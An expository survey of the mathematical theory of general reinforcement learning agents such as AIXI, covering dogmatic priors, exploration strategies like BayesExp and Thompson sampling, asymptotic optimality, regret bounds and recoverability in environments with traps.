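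With discounting, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π almost perfectly. After some number of steps k, little discount weight remains. There are only finitely many histories of up to k steps, and the expected reward of π under ξ is positive after each of them, so some ε > 0 is smaller than all these expected rewards. With the dogmatic prior for this ε, AIXI follows π for the first k steps in every environment, so its value in each environment is close to that of π.

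Some computable policies score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure $\Upsilon_\xi$. An AIXI with prior ξ′ that imitates one of them also scores close to the minimum on $\Upsilon_\xi$, even though it is Bayes optimal for ξ′. Conversely, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of ξ′ puts its score under ξ′ within ε of the maximum.

One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Take an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment weight 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − ε.

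The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. When there are two actions, the universal machine's first m random bits, which the agent cannot see, determine whether each action is flipped before the environment receives it. Every sequence of actions then leads to the same distribution over percepts, so every policy is Bayes optimal. The machine has to be built for a particular m, and the result fails if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

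### Why prediction is less sensitive

For prediction, the choice of universal machine matters much less. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that universal priors from different machines stay within constant factors of each other, so theorists usually prove results that hold for all of them. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions the related defence that such priors converge as data accumulate.

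The dogmatic prior is compatible with both points. Since ξ′ is at least ε times ξ, the earlier bound on total prediction error grows by only ln(1/ε), or about 4.6 for ε = 0.01. The two mixtures make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π. Their predictions differ for actions that π does not take, but an agent that follows π gets no data about those actions, so a constant factor that has little effect on prediction can determine every action.

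### Can a better choice of prior save the theory?

Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because no optimality result for it is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Hutter had expected AIXI to be universally optimal.

A defender can reply that Bayes optimality is coherent and was always relative to a prior. A player who really gives *a* a 15% chance of ending all reward is right to leave it alone, so any fault lies in the belief rather than the decision. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the subjectivist view of probability behind this reply. On this view, rationality requires coherent beliefs that change by conditioning on evidence, but it does not constrain the prior, which expresses assumptions that have no absolute justification. There is then no universal prior. The reply keeps the theory consistent but gives up its universality,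 since a dogmatic agent is as coherent as any other.

Preferring simple environments does not settle the choice of prior either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers over a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure. Even someone who accepts the razor has to choose a universal machine to measure simplicity, and that choice can produce the dogmatic prior.

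A more ambitious defence is that bad priors come from contrived machines, and that some natural class of machines would exclude them. Leike calls Markus Müller's (2010) attempt at this remarkable but unsuccessful. Müller considered a random process that moves between machines, with probabilities that depend on the length of the compiler, the program that lets one machine run the other's programs. The long-run share of time spent on each machine would have measured how natural that machine is, but the process has no stationary distribution.

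Another idea is to require short compilers between the chosen machine and a reference machine, in both directions. Leike objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. By his own figures, the requirement also seems to exclude little. The dogmatic machine needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run the reference machine's programs. That is 10 bits for ε = 0.001 and 2 bits for ε = ¼, and ε = ¼ is enough to enforce any policy whose expected reward is always more than a quarter of the maximum. The compiler in the other direction is short if π and ε are simple, and the policy "always press *b*" is very simple.

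AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, can fail even with a compiler of length zero. AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove do not overstate their own value. Leike constructs a machine that behaves exactly like the reference machine, but the proof system cannot prove that it does. With this machine, AIXItl cannot verify any program, so it has none to run.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer on natural machines. If a subclass of machines has properties desirable for induction, it cannot allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. This condition narrows down which machines could be natural but does not provide a way to find one. Such a restriction matters for action because the dogmatic prior arises from putting a large weight on a single added environment.

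*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that each person would choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages by counting the interpreters as part of their background information. The exact choice of machine matters little for the paper's bounds on induction if the machine keeps certain constants small. Agreement on a machine would also lead everyone to assign the same intelligence score to a given agent, but it would not show that the agreed prior lets an agent explore.

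## What a Bayesian agent learns about actions it does not take

If its prior has a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent eventually predicts the consequences of its own behaviour correctly. This guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows, so the agent's beliefs about other actions can stay wrong forever, and those beliefs determine whether it ever tries them.

### Learning the value of one's own policy

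Suppose the true environment μ has positive prior weight w(μ). Then for every policy π,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

with probability one when π and μ generate the history. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker version, in which the expected difference tends to zero. Leike proves the version above in three steps.

As in the bound on prediction errors, the proof starts from the fact that the mixture is at least w(μ) times μ, a property called dominance. Multiplying both sides by the policy's factor $\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$ gives

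$$\xi^\pi(h_{1:t})\ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(h_{1:t}).\quad\dagger$$

The dagger again marks the external policy assumption. The inequality requires the same π on both sides, and π must choose the actions taken.

Dominance carries over from finite histories to events that depend on the whole infinite history, such as "the long-run average reward exceeds ½". Any event with probability zero under $\xi^\pi$ therefore has probability zero under $\mu^\pi$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that in this situation the two distributions merge:

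$$D_t=\sup_A\big|\xi^\pi(A\mid h_{<t})-\mu^\pi(A\mid h_{<t})\big|\to 0,$$

where A ranges over all events. This is stronger than the earlier bound on prediction errors, which concerned only the next percept.

Value is the expectation of the normalized discounted reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Its expectations under two distributions at distance $D_t$ therefore differ by at most $D_t$, so the values converge too.

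The theorem needs less of the external policy assumption than most results in this section. It concerns a single policy, so it also holds when the environment responds to the policy, provided that the class contains the function $\mu_\pi$ that this particular policy faces. (A learning agent still counts as one policy, because its changes of behaviour are part of the function π.)

### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

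Convergence to the true value of π does not make π a good policy, because a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on a poor policy whose value it predicts perfectly. Orseau (2013) proved a more general result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. If the class contains all computable environments, then for every prior with positive weights there is an environment in which the Bayes-optimal agent never comes to act optimally.

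The proof, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment μ in which button *b* always gives reward ½. Pressing button *a* at step t gives reward 0 for $H_t(1/t)$ steps, the effective horizon, after which the agent can choose between the two buttons again. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, this horizon is 459 steps at t = 100 and 688 steps at t = 1,000. Rewards after that carry at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight, so the true value of any policy that presses *a* at step t is at most 1/t.

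The agent always expects more than this. It could press *b* forever, which is worth ½ in μ, and since μ is deterministic and never mispredicts, its posterior weight never drops below w(μ). At the buttons, therefore,

$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\ge w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\ge \tfrac12 w(\mu).\quad\dagger$$

If w(μ) = 0.1, the agent expects a value of at least 0.05 whenever it presses *a*, but from step 100 onward the true value is at most 0.01. Each time it presses *a* from then on, it overestimates the value of its own policy by at least 0.04. On-policy convergence allows only finitely many errors of this size, so the agent presses *a* only finitely often.

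Let ν be an environment that matches μ through the last press of *a*, and from then on gives reward 1 for every *a* and ½ for every *b*. The agent sees the same percepts as in μ, so it keeps pressing *b*. At every later step, its value is ½ and the optimal value is 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect, because the agent expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. The inequality above depends on the external policy assumption, because it assumes that μ would give reward ½ for *b* to an agent that abandoned its current policy.

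The result refuted a conjecture by Hutter that AIXI's average shortfall from the optimal value would tend to zero in every computable environment.

### When Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

In smaller classes, a Bayesian agent may explore enough. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward per step approaches the optimum in every environment of the class as the agent's lifetime grows. He proves that if any policy has this property, the Bayes-optimal one does too. If some policy falls short of the optimum by $\Delta_\nu$ in each environment ν, the Bayes-optimal policy falls short in μ by at most

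$$\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu.$$

If ten environments have equal weight and some policy loses at most 0.001 per step in each, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.01 per step in any of them.

The discounted version compares values after a history, so it has to specify which policy and environment generated that history. Leike reports that the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book left this implicit. In his formulation, the policy π and the true environment μ generate the history. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ such that for every ν in the class,

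$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^{\pi_t}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with } \mu^\pi\text{-probability one}.$$

Then $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}(h_{<t})\to 0$ with $\mu^\pi$-probability one. Each $\pi_t$ applies from step $t$ onward and must do well in every $\nu$, even though the history came from $\mu$.

The proof compares three policies in the same environments:

$$\begin{aligned}
w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\big(V_\mu^*-V_\mu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big)&\le\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}\big)\\
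&\le\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\big(V_\nu^*-V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big).\quad\dagger
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds non-negative terms, and the second holds because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi_\xi^*$. The last sum tends to zero by assumption, but the posterior weight of μ does not, since the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. The difference in brackets on the left must therefore tend to zero.

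If π is a separate policy that explores a lot, the theorem shows only that a Bayesian agent taking over after that policy's history would act well. Showing that the agent succeeds on its own requires the condition to hold for π = $\pi_\xi^*$ and every μ in the class.

The condition holds for ergodic MDPs with finitely many states if the effective horizon grows without bound, which is why dogmatic priors do no lasting harm there. Let $\pi_t$ ignore the history before step t, explore for N steps, and then act on what it has found. With power weights 1/(t(t + 1)), those N steps carry a fraction N/(t + N) of the remaining weight. For N = 1,000, this fraction is half at t = 1,000 and 1% at t = 99,000. If N grows slowly with t, the policy's estimates of the MDP become exact in the limit. This policy works after any history, including the Bayesian agent's own.

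With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, the next 1,000 steps carry over 99.99% of the remaining weight at every age, so the argument fails, and its conclusion is false too. In the example of the two slot machines, suppose that environment 1, where *a* is the better button, has prior weight 0.001. Knowing that environment 1 is the true one would gain the player 0.2 per step, or 20 in total discounted reward, so the expected gain from finding out is at most 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. A single press of *a* loses about 0.3 in environment 2, which is much more likely. The player therefore never presses *a*, and the weight of environment 1 stays at 0.001 forever. With power weights, the value lost by testing *a* for N steps shrinks to zero as the player ages, while the expected gain in value stays near 0.0002, so the player eventually runs the test.

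### Three forms of asymptotic optimality

Let $d_t=V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$ be the value that the agent loses by following π from step t onward, on a history generated by π and μ. A policy is asymptotically optimal if $d_t$ tends to zero for every μ in the class, in one of these senses:

| form | requirement |
|---|---|
| strong | $d_t\to 0$ with probability one |
| in mean | $\mathbb{E}[d_t]\to 0$ |
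| weak | $(d_1+\cdots+d_t)/t\to 0$ with probability one |

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. If the loss is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, its average tends to zero but its expectation does not. Conversely, suppose time is divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and the loss is 1 throughout block k with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss tends to zero, but with probability one there are infinitely many blocks with loss 1. Each raises the average to about ½ or more by its end, so the average does not tend to zero.

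All three definitions compare the agent with the best it can still do, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study which forms of asymptotic optimality agents can achieve in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They prove three negative results for deterministic policies.

The first is that no such policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose *b* always gives reward ½ and *a* gives 0. A strongly optimal policy cannot infinitely often press *a* throughout a stretch that holds a quarter of its remaining discount weight, since each time would lower its value by at least ⅛. So there is a step T after which it never does this again. Let ν be the same environment, except that once the agent has pressed *a* throughout such a stretch after T, every *a* gives reward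 1. The policy never unlocks this reward, so after T its value is at most ½, while pressing *a* at every step would be worth at least ¾. The environment ν is computable even if the policy is not, because a program for it needs only T and the discount function.

The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. The proof constructs a computable environment that runs the policy's program and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that differ from the policy's choice. This proof does not cover policies that randomize.

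Third, under the power weights 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so the agent may have to press *a* from step t to step 2t to get a hidden reward. Suppose *b* gives a reward of ½ and *a* gives ¼. If the agent makes such runs of *a* infinitely often, its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 below the optimum. If it eventually stops making them, it misses the hidden reward in some environment and loses at least ⅛ at every later step.

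For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability one. It lists all the environments and normally follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits the history. At each step t, it has probability 1/t of starting a burst of about log t random actions. These bursts take up about 100 of the first million steps.

Each environment that the policy abandons stays refuted, and the true environment μ is on the list, so the policy eventually settles on one environment ν. Suppose the optimal policy for ν did badly in μ on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. Then infinitely many bursts would start at steps where it does badly. In each long enough burst, the random actions have a fixed positive chance of matching the optimal policy for μ over a whole horizon, which would produce a percept that refutes ν. This eventually happens with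 probability one, so the policy cannot settle on ν.

The guarantee gives no information about realistic time spans. For γ = 0.99 and a 1% tolerance, the horizon is 459 steps, and bursts cover it only after about $10^{199}$ steps. With two actions, the chance of a match is then $2^{-460}$ per burst.

### BayesExp

Random bursts ignore what the agent already knows. Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike describes, explores only when there is something to learn. It uses a second value function, the information the agent expects to gain about the environment. Formally, this is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Given thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that decrease to zero, BayesExp repeats the following steps:

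1. Compute the largest expected information gain that any policy can achieve within the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
2. If it exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, follow the policy that achieves it for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, take one step of the Bayes-optimal policy.

The slot-machine player who gives environment 1 a weight of 0.001 has about 0.011 bits of uncertainty. Several hundred presses of *a* would remove nearly all of it, so BayesExp tries *a* once the threshold falls below that level. The ordinary Bayesian player never tries *a*, because it values information only for the reward it brings.

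BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class, including classes of stochastic environments, if the horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. This condition limits the time spent exploring. When the prior has finite entropy, that entropy bounds the expected number of exploration phases. For example, an agent that starts with one bit of uncertainty can expect at most 100 phases with an expected information gain above 0.01 bits each. In general, the number of phases up to step $t$ is of order $1/\varepsilon_t$ and each lasts at most about $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so under the condition the fraction of time spent exploring goes to zero.

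When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy could give it much new information within the horizon. The mixture's predictions are then nearly correct for every policy, including those the agent is not following, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal in μ. This step relies on the external policy assumption, because the agent applies what it learned while exploring to a policy that does not explore.

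Suitable thresholds exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric and subgeometric discounting meet this requirement, but power discounting does not.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling needs no separate measure of information. William Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to general environments. The agent samples an environment ρ from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for ρ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and then samples again. Following one policy for a whole horizon lets the agent find rewards that only a long sequence of actions can reach.

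On the slot machines, with a weight of 0.001 on environment 1, the agent draws that environment in about one phase in a thousand. It then presses *a* for hundreds of steps, which leaves little doubt about which environment is true.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in every countable class that contains the true environment μ, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. Intuitively, there are three cases for a drawn environment ρ. Its optimal policy may be nearly optimal in μ, in which case the agent does well. ρ may predict more reward than μ can give, and then the lower rewards the agent receives are evidence against ρ. Or ρ may predict too little reward. Following ρ's optimal policy may never expose this error, but the agent sometimes draws another environment whose policy earns more than ρ predicted, which is also evidence against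 ρ.

Random rewards make this argument hard to carry out, so the actual proof uses merging. Write $\pi_T$ for the Thompson sampling policy. On-policy merging implies that, after enough time, most of the posterior weight lies on environments ρ that nearly agree with μ about everything that can happen under $\pi_T$. But $\pi_T$ itself sometimes follows the optimal policy for μ and sometimes the one for ρ. If every plausible environment has posterior weight at least w, the agent follows either policy for a full horizon with probability at least w². (The square appears because a horizon that starts in the middle of a phase can include two draws.) Any disagreement between ρ and μ about these policies would therefore show up under $\pi_T$, shrunk by a factor of at most w². Since μ and ρ nearly agree under $\pi_T$, they nearly agree about both optimal policies:

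$$V_\mu^*=V_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*}\le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*}\approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}.\quad\dagger$$

The policy that the agent follows after drawing ρ is thus nearly optimal in μ.

The argument assumes that what the agent observes while it randomizes is also what it would observe if it followed one of these policies permanently. Suppose a slot machine inspects the player's program and behaves like environment 1 for programs that never randomize and like environment 2 for all others. Thompson sampling randomizes, so it faces environment 2, identifies it correctly and settles on *b*, with an average reward of 0.6. A program that always presses *a* gets 0.8. On-policy value convergence still holds for both programs.

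Thompson sampling explores less thoroughly than BayesExp. It only tries actions that are optimal in at least one environment with positive posterior weight, so its beliefs about other actions can stay wrong. It can also explore when that is not worthwhile. Leike and colleagues give the example of a bandit whose first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, while one of n other arms gives 1 and the rest give 0. The Bayes-optimal player stays with the first arm if its reward is close enough to 1. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms on average before it finds the best one.

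### Is strong optimality possible?

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In the counterexample by Leike and colleagues, action *b* gives reward ½ at the start state, while *a* gives 0 and leads to a second state. Both actions give 0 there, but *b* returns directly to the start state and *a* takes one step longer. The class also contains environments $\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots$, where $\nu_k$ behaves the same way until step k, after which taking *a* twice makes a better reward available.

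The agent never rules out the environments that may still change, so it tests the double press infinitely often. After the first *a*, the best move in the true environment is to turn back, which has value γ/2 under geometric discounting. But the agent is committed to the drawn environment for a whole phase and will certainly press *a* again, so its value is at most γ²/2. The loss is at least (γ − γ²)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. With probability one, this loss recurs infinitely often, but it becomes rare enough that its expectation tends to zero.

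Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step could avoid this loss under strong assumptions about discounting, because the agent might stop a test that loses reward after taking only its first step. They left open whether any randomized policy is strongly optimal in general environments, since the 2011 impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces an agent called Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. If Inq's horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimal value with probability one in every computable environment, including random ones.

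## Traps, recoverability and regret bounds

An agent can be asymptotically optimal even after making a mistake that loses it nearly all its future reward. Regret includes this lost reward, so guarantees about regret need assumptions about how much reward an agent can lose through a mistake.

### Regret and the two-environment trap

Leike and colleagues define the regret of a policy π in an environment μ after T steps as

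$$R_T(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big].\quad\dagger$$

The rewards are undiscounted. The two expectations are over separate runs, so the comparison policy π′ starts at step 1 in a fresh copy of μ that the agent's actions have never affected, as in policy regret. The dagger marks the external policy assumption, because both copies must follow the same function μ even though different policies interact with them. Regret is sublinear if $R_T/T$ tends to zero, which means the agent's expected average reward approaches that of the best policy.

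Two environments are enough to show that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. In $\mu_a$, taking action *a* at the first step leads to reward 1 forever and taking *b* leads to reward 0 forever. In $\mu_b$, the two actions are swapped. An agent that first takes *a* with probability $p$ has expected regret $(1 - p)T$ over $T$ steps in $\mu_a$ and $pT$ in $\mu_b$. These add up to $T$, so the agent's expected regret is at least $T/2$ in at least one of the two environments. The agent can tell from the first reward which environment it is in, but its later actions cannot change its rewards.

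*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to low reward forever, so the agent risks a permanent loss of reward whether it tries the action or not.

After the agent presses *b* in $\mu_a$, its value and the optimal value are both 0. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments, even one with regret T.

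### Diameter and the cost of a mistake

Now suppose the agent can undo the damage. A machine gives reward 1 at each step that leaves it working and 0 at each step that leaves it broken. Pressing *b* breaks a working machine, and each press of *a* on a broken machine has a 1% chance of repairing it. In a second environment, the buttons again have swapped roles. A wrong first press now loses an expected reward of 100, because a repair takes 100 presses on average. An agent that tosses a coin for the first press and then acts on what it has learned has a regret of at most 50, however large T is.

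An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second. Its diameter is the expected travel time between the worst pair of states, using the fastest policy for each pair:

$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\min_\pi\mathbb{E}^\pi[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s'].$$

The repairable machine has diameter 100. The trap has infinite diameter, since no policy leads from reward 0 back to reward 1.

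A weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as a start-up screen. The diameter of such an MDP can be infinite, but the best long-run average reward is the same from every state.

The word "ergodic" has several meanings in this literature. Ryabko and Hutter call an MDP ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. For an MDP with finitely many states, this is the same as being communicating. Other authors require every policy to visit all the states. The repairable machine is ergodic only in the first sense, because a player who never presses *b* never reaches the broken state.

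The standard regret bound for communicating MDPs belongs to UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010. UCRL2 keeps the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations and acts as if it were in the one with the highest average reward. With S states and A actions, its regret is with high probability at most of order

$$D\,S\sqrt{AT},$$

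up to a logarithmic factor. (The bound measures regret against T times the best long-run average reward, which differs from the best expected total over T steps by at most D.)

The diameter D appears in the regret bound because it limits how much the agent's current state can matter. The agent can get from a worse state to a better one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 in reward per step, so the two states differ by at most D in total future reward. After n visits to a state-action pair, the estimated transition probabilities are off by about $\sqrt{S/n}$ in total, so the predicted future reward is off by about $D\sqrt{S/n}$ per visit. Summing over N visits gives about $2D\sqrt{SN}$. The total over all SA state-action pairs is largest when the T steps are spread evenly among them, and is then about $2DS\sqrt{AT}$.

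No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$, a lower bound that Leike and colleagues also cite from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer. With D = 10, S = 10, A = 2 and two million steps, the UCRL2 expression is 200,000 and the lower bound is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 2019, Zihan Zhang and Xiangyang Ji matched the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but their algorithm is too slow to run in practice. In 2024, Victor Boone and Zhang gave a tractable algorithm with regret of the same order. Further work on the worst case can therefore improve only the logarithmic factors and the amount of computation.

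These bounds assume that the agent observes the state. Leike and colleagues mention an intermediate case, where the agent has a countable list of functions from histories to states. If a suitable function on the list yields a weakly communicating MDP, the agent can achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

### Value-stable environments

A general history-based environment need not have states to return to, so its diameter may be undefined. Ryabko and Hutter instead consider whether an agent can return to a level of reward. They imagine two people in the same environment. One makes k possibly bad moves, then learns what the environment is and acts as well as possible. The other acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if the first person can collect as much reward as the second from then on, apart from a one-time loss that grows more slowly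 than k.

Formally, let $r^*_1,r^*_2,\ldots$ be a fixed sequence of numbers whose average tends to the best achievable average reward. For every history $h_{<k}$ there must be a policy whose rewards satisfy

$$P\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n}(r^*_i-r_i)>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\ \Big|\ h_{<k}\Big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

Here d(k, ε)/k tends to zero as k grows, and φ(n, ε) has a finite sum over n for each ε > 0. The function φ must not depend on the history, so no history can make the rewards settle arbitrarily slowly.

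Ryabko and Hutter prove that any countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, whose long-run average reward is the best possible in each of them. When the environments are deterministic, the policy exploits the first environment on a list that fits the history. Occasionally it tries to reach the higher average that another environment on the list would allow, and a failed attempt rules that environment out. These attempts do not lower the long-run average, because the reward lost in recovering from k steps is much less than k.

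Every finite MDP that is ergodic in their sense is value-stable, and so are some environments that no finite POMDP can represent. An infinite ladder is not value-stable. The agent gets reward 1 for staying on the bottom rung and 0 for staying on any other rung or moving up or down one rung. After k steps up, it needs k steps to get back. It can still reach an average reward of 1, but its loss is proportional to k, which value-stability rules out.

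Slow recovery can make learning impossible. Suppose that action *a* always gives reward ½ and action *b* gives 0. In alternative environments, *b* gives 1 whenever the agent has chosen *a* at least s times and its longest run of consecutive *b*s exceeds its total number of *a*s. To test for this, the agent must spend more than half its steps so far on *b*. If it keeps testing forever and there is no hidden reward, its average reward repeatedly falls below ¼, although always choosing *a* would give ½. If it stops testing, it misses the reward of 1 for some value of s. Value-stability is not strictly necessary, however, because a self-optimizing policy exists if the class excludes the environment without a hidden reward.

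For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter use a weaker target: the average reward that the agent can still secure after the worst possible history. A version of their theorem shows that some policy attains at least this much. In $\mu_a$ the worst history leads to reward 0 forever, so the guarantee is trivial there.

### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues state a condition for discounted value. An environment ν is recoverable if

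$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi_\nu^*}[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})]-\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the optimal value at step t for an agent that has acted optimally all along. The second is the optimal value for an agent that has followed some other policy, possibly the worst one, and switches to the optimal policy at step t. The difference must go to zero as t grows, so late mistakes must reduce value by less and less relative to the remaining discount weight.

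This makes the condition very demanding under geometric discounting. With γ = 0.99, the optimal value is about 0.50 when the repairable machine is broken and 1 when it is working. The gap is the same at every time step because the effective horizon never grows, so this MDP is not recoverable even though the machine can be repaired. An environment could satisfy the condition only if repairs became faster over time or if past actions never mattered, as in a bandit. With the earlier subgeometric weights, the gap is about 0.33 at step 10,000 and 0.05 at step one million. Whenever the effective horizon grows without bound, every weakly communicating finite-state POMDP is recoverable.

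The main theorem assumes that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Under these assumptions, if the environment μ is recoverable and the policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean, then the regret of π in μ is sublinear. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment in its class.

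To prove this, let $\pi_T$ be the policy with the highest expected total reward over T steps (here not the Thompson sampling policy). At any late enough step t,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}[V_\mu^{\pi_T}]\le\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}[V_\mu^*]\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^*]\approx\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[V_\mu^{\pi}].\quad\dagger$$

The inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimal value. The first approximation applies recoverability to both policies, and the second is asymptotic optimality in mean. From some step $t_0$ onward, the agent's expected discounted future reward is therefore less than ε below that of the best policy. A lemma turns this into a bound on undiscounted rewards:

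$$R_T(\pi,\mu)\le t_0+\varepsilon(T-t_0+1)+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}H_T(\varepsilon).$$

With ε = 0.01, $t_0$ = 1,000 and a horizon of 459 steps, the regret bound after a million steps is about 11,500, or 1.1% of the highest possible reward. But the theorem gives no estimate of $t_0$, so it provides no rate, unlike the bound for UCRL2.

The conditions on discounting prevent the agent from neglecting steps that count fully toward regret. If some weights are zero, the agent has no reason to act well at those steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, the agent may keep spending a constant fraction of its time exploring.

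Without recoverability, even an agent that knows μ and maximizes discounted reward can have linear regret. Suppose pressing *a* first gives reward 1 for ten steps and 0 afterwards, while pressing *b* first gives 0 for ten steps and 1 afterwards. With γ = 0.9, *a* has value 0.65 and *b* has value 0.35. The agent chooses *a*, so its regret after T steps is T − 20.

The converse of the theorem is false. In a bandit where one arm always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0, an agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of 20 after a million steps. Under geometric discounting, it loses at least 1 − γ in value at each of those steps, so it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

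### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

In an environment with traps, asymptotic optimality can lead to harm. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The environment may still give occasional rewards of 1, even infinitely many.

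An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting a recognizable opportunity to cause it. More exactly, a situation that a program can recognize must recur forever, and following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps k from that situation must cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε > 0. The theorem is that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense, with probability one. The same holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents if accessibility is redefined to require that the opportunities arise in a positive fraction of all steps.

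The proof first shows that the agent follows every computable policy infinitely often from any recurring situation. Suppose instead that it follows some computable policy from such a situation only n times. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has done this n + 1 times, and gives reward 1 forever after that. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent will ever see. In it, the agent could get a value of 1 by following the policy once more each time the situation recurs, but its own value stays below 1 by an amount that does not vanish. It is therefore not strongly optimal in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

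If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing an event, the chance that the event has not happened after 500 separate attempts is at most 0.7%. With infinitely many attempts, it happens with probability one. The paper takes its title from the case where the event is the agent's destruction. In that case, the agent either is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer bring about its destruction. They admit that if destruction is defined narrowly, it could become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity.

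The result depends on the size of the class of environments. An agent has to try every dangerous action only if its standard of success includes environments where such actions eventually lead to high reward, even after many bad outcomes. Given their result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

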